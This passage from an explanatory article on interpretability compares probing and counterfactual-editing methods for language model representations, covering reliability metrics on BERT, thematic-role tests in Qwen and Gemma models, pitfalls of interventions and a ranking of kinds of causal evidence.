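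$$S=1-\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_k|p_k-\tilde p_k|$$

where $m$ is the largest shift that was possible. Suppose the probe's probability that the nearest noun is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The shift is 0.2 and the largest possible one was 0.8, so $S=0.75$.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness $C$ and intervention selectivity:

$$R=\frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

For $C=0.9$ and $S=0.5$, the reliability is $0.9/1.4=0.64$, below the ordinary average of 0.70. The gap widens as $C$ and $S$ move further apart. An edit that does nothing can have a perfect intervention selectivity of 1, but its completeness is 0, so its reliability is also 0.

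Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences from Wikipedia. The target was the number of the subject ("boy") and the other property was the number of a nearer noun ("keys"). These are the results in the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
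| FGSM | Gradient-based, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient-based, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient-based, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Gradient-based edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, but no method was reliable in every layer. More reliable edits generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb, and in most settings AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong form almost every time.

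AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers, so the gap between their results comes from what each does with the directions it finds. Canby and colleagues conclude that removal may be a poor way to test whether a model uses a property. But they acknowledge that no English sentence corresponds to a vector without grammatical number, and the validation probes were never trained on such vectors, so some of the low completeness may be probe error. The study did not test mean projection or LEACE, which passed the random-direction control in later experiments by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues. Counterfactual edits are still preferable where the property has a natural opposite, but a well-controlled removal remains useful evidence.

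Reliability also covers only the properties an experiment checks. This one checked a single property, so an edit that scrambled the vocabulary could still have scored well. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives a geometric reason to expect side effects. If $f_j$ and $f_k$ are the directions for two features, moving a vector by $\delta$ along $f_j$ changes its reading along $f_k$ by $\delta\,(f_j\cdot f_k)$. The edit therefore has little effect on another feature only when the two directions are nearly perpendicular.

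A more recent method does without an editing probe. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, shift the vector so that the target word becomes more likely and the original word less likely. In the final layer, for "are" and "is", each step is

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(u_{\text{are}}-u_{\text{is}})$$

where $u$ is the vector the model uses to score each word. On the same collection of Wikipedia sentences, reliability was 0.87 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.89 in the small model Pythia-70M, compared with 0.77 and 0.49 for AlterRep.

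This makes it more useful for controlling the output, but not for testing whether the model uses the subject's number. The edit is constructed to raise the score of "are" relative to "is", so it does this whether or not the model uses that number to choose between them. The experiment does show that moving along the direction separating the two verbs also changes the subject number that a probe predicts.

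### Roles in three language models

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues combine decoding, counterfactual edits and removal in *A Bag of Concepts?* (November 2026) to test whether a particular part of a model's internal state contains information about thematic roles. They study Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT.

Gurnee and colleagues had identified that part, the verbalizable workspace, earlier in 2026. Each word in the vocabulary has a direction, and moving the internal state along that direction tends to make the word more likely in the output. For each sentence, Dawlah and colleagues approximate the state by a weighted sum of at most 16 of these directions. They call this sum the J-space component, and the rest of the state is the remainder.

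The models clearly work out the roles somewhere. After each sentence came the prompt "Question: Who treated someone? Answer: The", and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two candidates. In a published example, these were the log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer":

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds of "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | agent | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | agent | +8.37 |
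| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | patient | −2.38 |

The decoding test used linear probes to predict the role from the state at the end of the sentence. As a control, it also applied them to a random 16-dimensional subspace.

| Input to the probe | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
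| Remainder | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space component | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

Chance is 0.5, so the verbalizable part contains very little role information that a linear probe can read, and slightly less than a random subspace does. Nonlinear probes did not reverse the order. The remainder is almost as informative as the full state.

Even the high scores do not show that the models have a general code for roles. The experiment used three noun pairs (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger). When the researchers trained the probe on two pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283 for the full state and 0.320 for the J-space component. Reversing the probe's answers would have given accuracies of 0.717 and 0.680, so the cue it had learned usually gave the wrong answer for the new pair.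 Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the probing setup, since it happened with every input.

Transfer was better at the noun itself, with accuracies of 0.594 to 0.644 for the full state and 0.510 to 0.524 for the J-space component. These accuracies are low partly because the task limits them. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" are identical up to "doctor". In models where tokens draw only on earlier text, the vector for "doctor" is therefore the same in both sentences, and no probe on it can tell agent from patient. If the role is clear whenever the noun comes second, the best possible accuracy on such sentences is 0.75. The random subspace reached 0.713 in Qwen, against 0.594 for the full state, so the probe on the full state probably also overfitted to the training pairs.

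**Steering.** The researchers next pushed the state at the noun along a direction fitted to that noun, once towards "agent" and once towards "patient". A push might simply make the model more likely to say "doctor" in every sentence. Their binding score cancels that effect. Let $G_0$ be the gap in log-odds between sentences where the doctor is the agent and sentences where the doctor is the patient, and let $G_+$ and $G_-$ be the same gap after the two pushes. The score is

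$$B=G_0-\frac{G_++G_-}{2}$$

In the example, the averages for the two roles are 8.56 and −1.69, so $G_0=10.25$. Adding the same amount to all four log-odds leaves the gap at 10.25 and gives a score of 0. If a push towards "agent" mainly affected sentences where the doctor is the patient, and the opposite push mainly affected sentences where the doctor is the agent, both would narrow the gap and the score would be positive.

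The pushes changed the answers in Gemma-3-12B by +0.94 and −0.99, while a random push changed them by −0.01. But no model had a binding score that clearly differed from the controls. At the strongest setting in Gemma-3-27B-IT, the score was −0.18, compared with −0.22 for a direction for someone not in the sentence.

This is weak evidence against the use of roles. The researchers found the direction by asking which change to the state would make the model name the doctor instead of the other person, so it unsurprisingly affected naming more than roles. A direction based on the difference between average agent and patient states would have been more relevant, but it was too unstable to use at the end of the sentence.

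A check on the strength of the editing method also failed. The researchers swapped the J-space components of two nouns, which should have made the model name the other noun more often. They required the probability to change by at least 0.05, but the largest change was 0.0048. The steering result could therefore mean either that the directions are irrelevant to roles or that the edits were too weak, as Dawlah and colleagues acknowledge.

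Finally, the researchers deleted the state's projection onto the ten most active word directions. To isolate the damage specific to roles, they measured how much the deletion reduced the model's margin on questions about roles, then subtracted the reduction on questions about which person matched a professional cue.

In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removal at the noun caused a specific loss of 0.275, compared with 0.006 for a random subspace. Accuracy on roles fell from 0.990 to 0.740. The result held for three ways of computing the word directions. The loss at the noun was only 0.014 in Qwen. It was 0.273 in Gemma-3-12B, but that model's accuracy on the comparison questions also fell, so the damage may not be specific to roles. Removal at the end of the sentence had almost no effect in any model.

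The result in Gemma-3-27B-IT shows that the model's answers to role questions depend on something in those directions, but not that the directions encode the role. The first noun's vector often can't contain its role, so the directions may instead identify the noun in a form the model needs at later tokens to assign it one.

### Edits that work for the wrong reason

An intervention can also give a false positive. Barez and colleagues cite an argument by Makelov and colleagues (2023) that an edit may change behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use.

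For example, suppose a representation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but the model's output depends only on the second, which is 0 for every real sentence. A researcher patches a singular sentence, (−1, 0), with the values of a plural one, (1, 0), but only along the diagonal direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which gives (0, 1). The output changes because the patch changes the second coordinate from 0 to 1, even though the model never uses the first.

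Two checks reveal the problem. The first is to patch the whole vector. This gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, so an effect that appears only in the smaller patch is suspicious. The second is to compare edited vectors with the range of real ones. Here the edited vector has a value of 1 in a coordinate that is otherwise always 0.

The objection is less serious for a similarity ranking. If all the candidate embeddings have length 1 and the same value in the unused coordinate, changing that coordinate in the query adds the same amount to every dot product and leaves the order unchanged. The objection applies fully when a decoder or neural classifier produces the output, because an unusual vector can affect either one unpredictably.

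Another objection concerns the alignment map, which translates a network's internal states into the variables of a proposed explanation, such as "the agent is the lawyer". Barez and colleagues report a result by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that a complex enough map can make any network, even one with random weights, appear to follow the explanation. A probe flexible enough to learn the arbitrary labels of a control task has a similar problem.

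One response is to allow only simple maps. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) studies sentences like "the book that the nurse read", where an earlier phrase fills a gap after the verb. It uses distributed alignment search, which learns where to patch, but restricts the search to a single direction, which allows far less freedom than a nonlinear map. However, a linear search could miss a code that the model uses, since nonlinear edits were more reliable than linear ones in most layers of BERT in the study by Canby and colleagues.

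Another safeguard is to test the learned map on new material, since a map that had only memorised its training sentences would not be expected to transfer. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes experiments that implant a representation from one filler-gap construction in another. The edits had stronger effects when the subjects of both sentences were animate or both were inanimate. The constructions therefore share some structure, but that structure depends partly on the words. Running the same search on an untrained network would also show how much of the success comes from the search itself.

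### What each kind of evidence supports

*Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) uses three modest terms for the results of such edits. A feature is partially sufficient if activating it produces the effect, functionally necessary if suppressing it causes harm, and specific if matched random edits do neither. All three apply only to the model, the inputs and the kind of edit tested. With the same limits, the following list runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

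1. **Removing the property changes nothing.** This supports no firm conclusion, because the removal may be incomplete or the model may have another copy of the information.
2. **A probe beats a control task and an untrained encoder.** The property is decodable from the vectors of sentences like those in the training set.
3. **The probe also works on new words and constructions.** The vectors encode the property in a form that does not depend on particular words.
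4. **Neighbours share the property when word overlap is equal.** The property, or something closely correlated with it, is visible in distances.
5. **Removing the property does more harm than control edits of equal size.** The output depends on information that the removal destroyed.
6. **A counterfactual edit changes the output as predicted, while controls do not and other properties stay the same.** Changing the vector in this way is enough to change the output.
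7. **The results in 5 and 6 both hold for new words and constructions, and the edited vectors stay within the range of real ones.** The model, or the system that takes the embedding as input, uses the property in approximately the form that the edit assumes.
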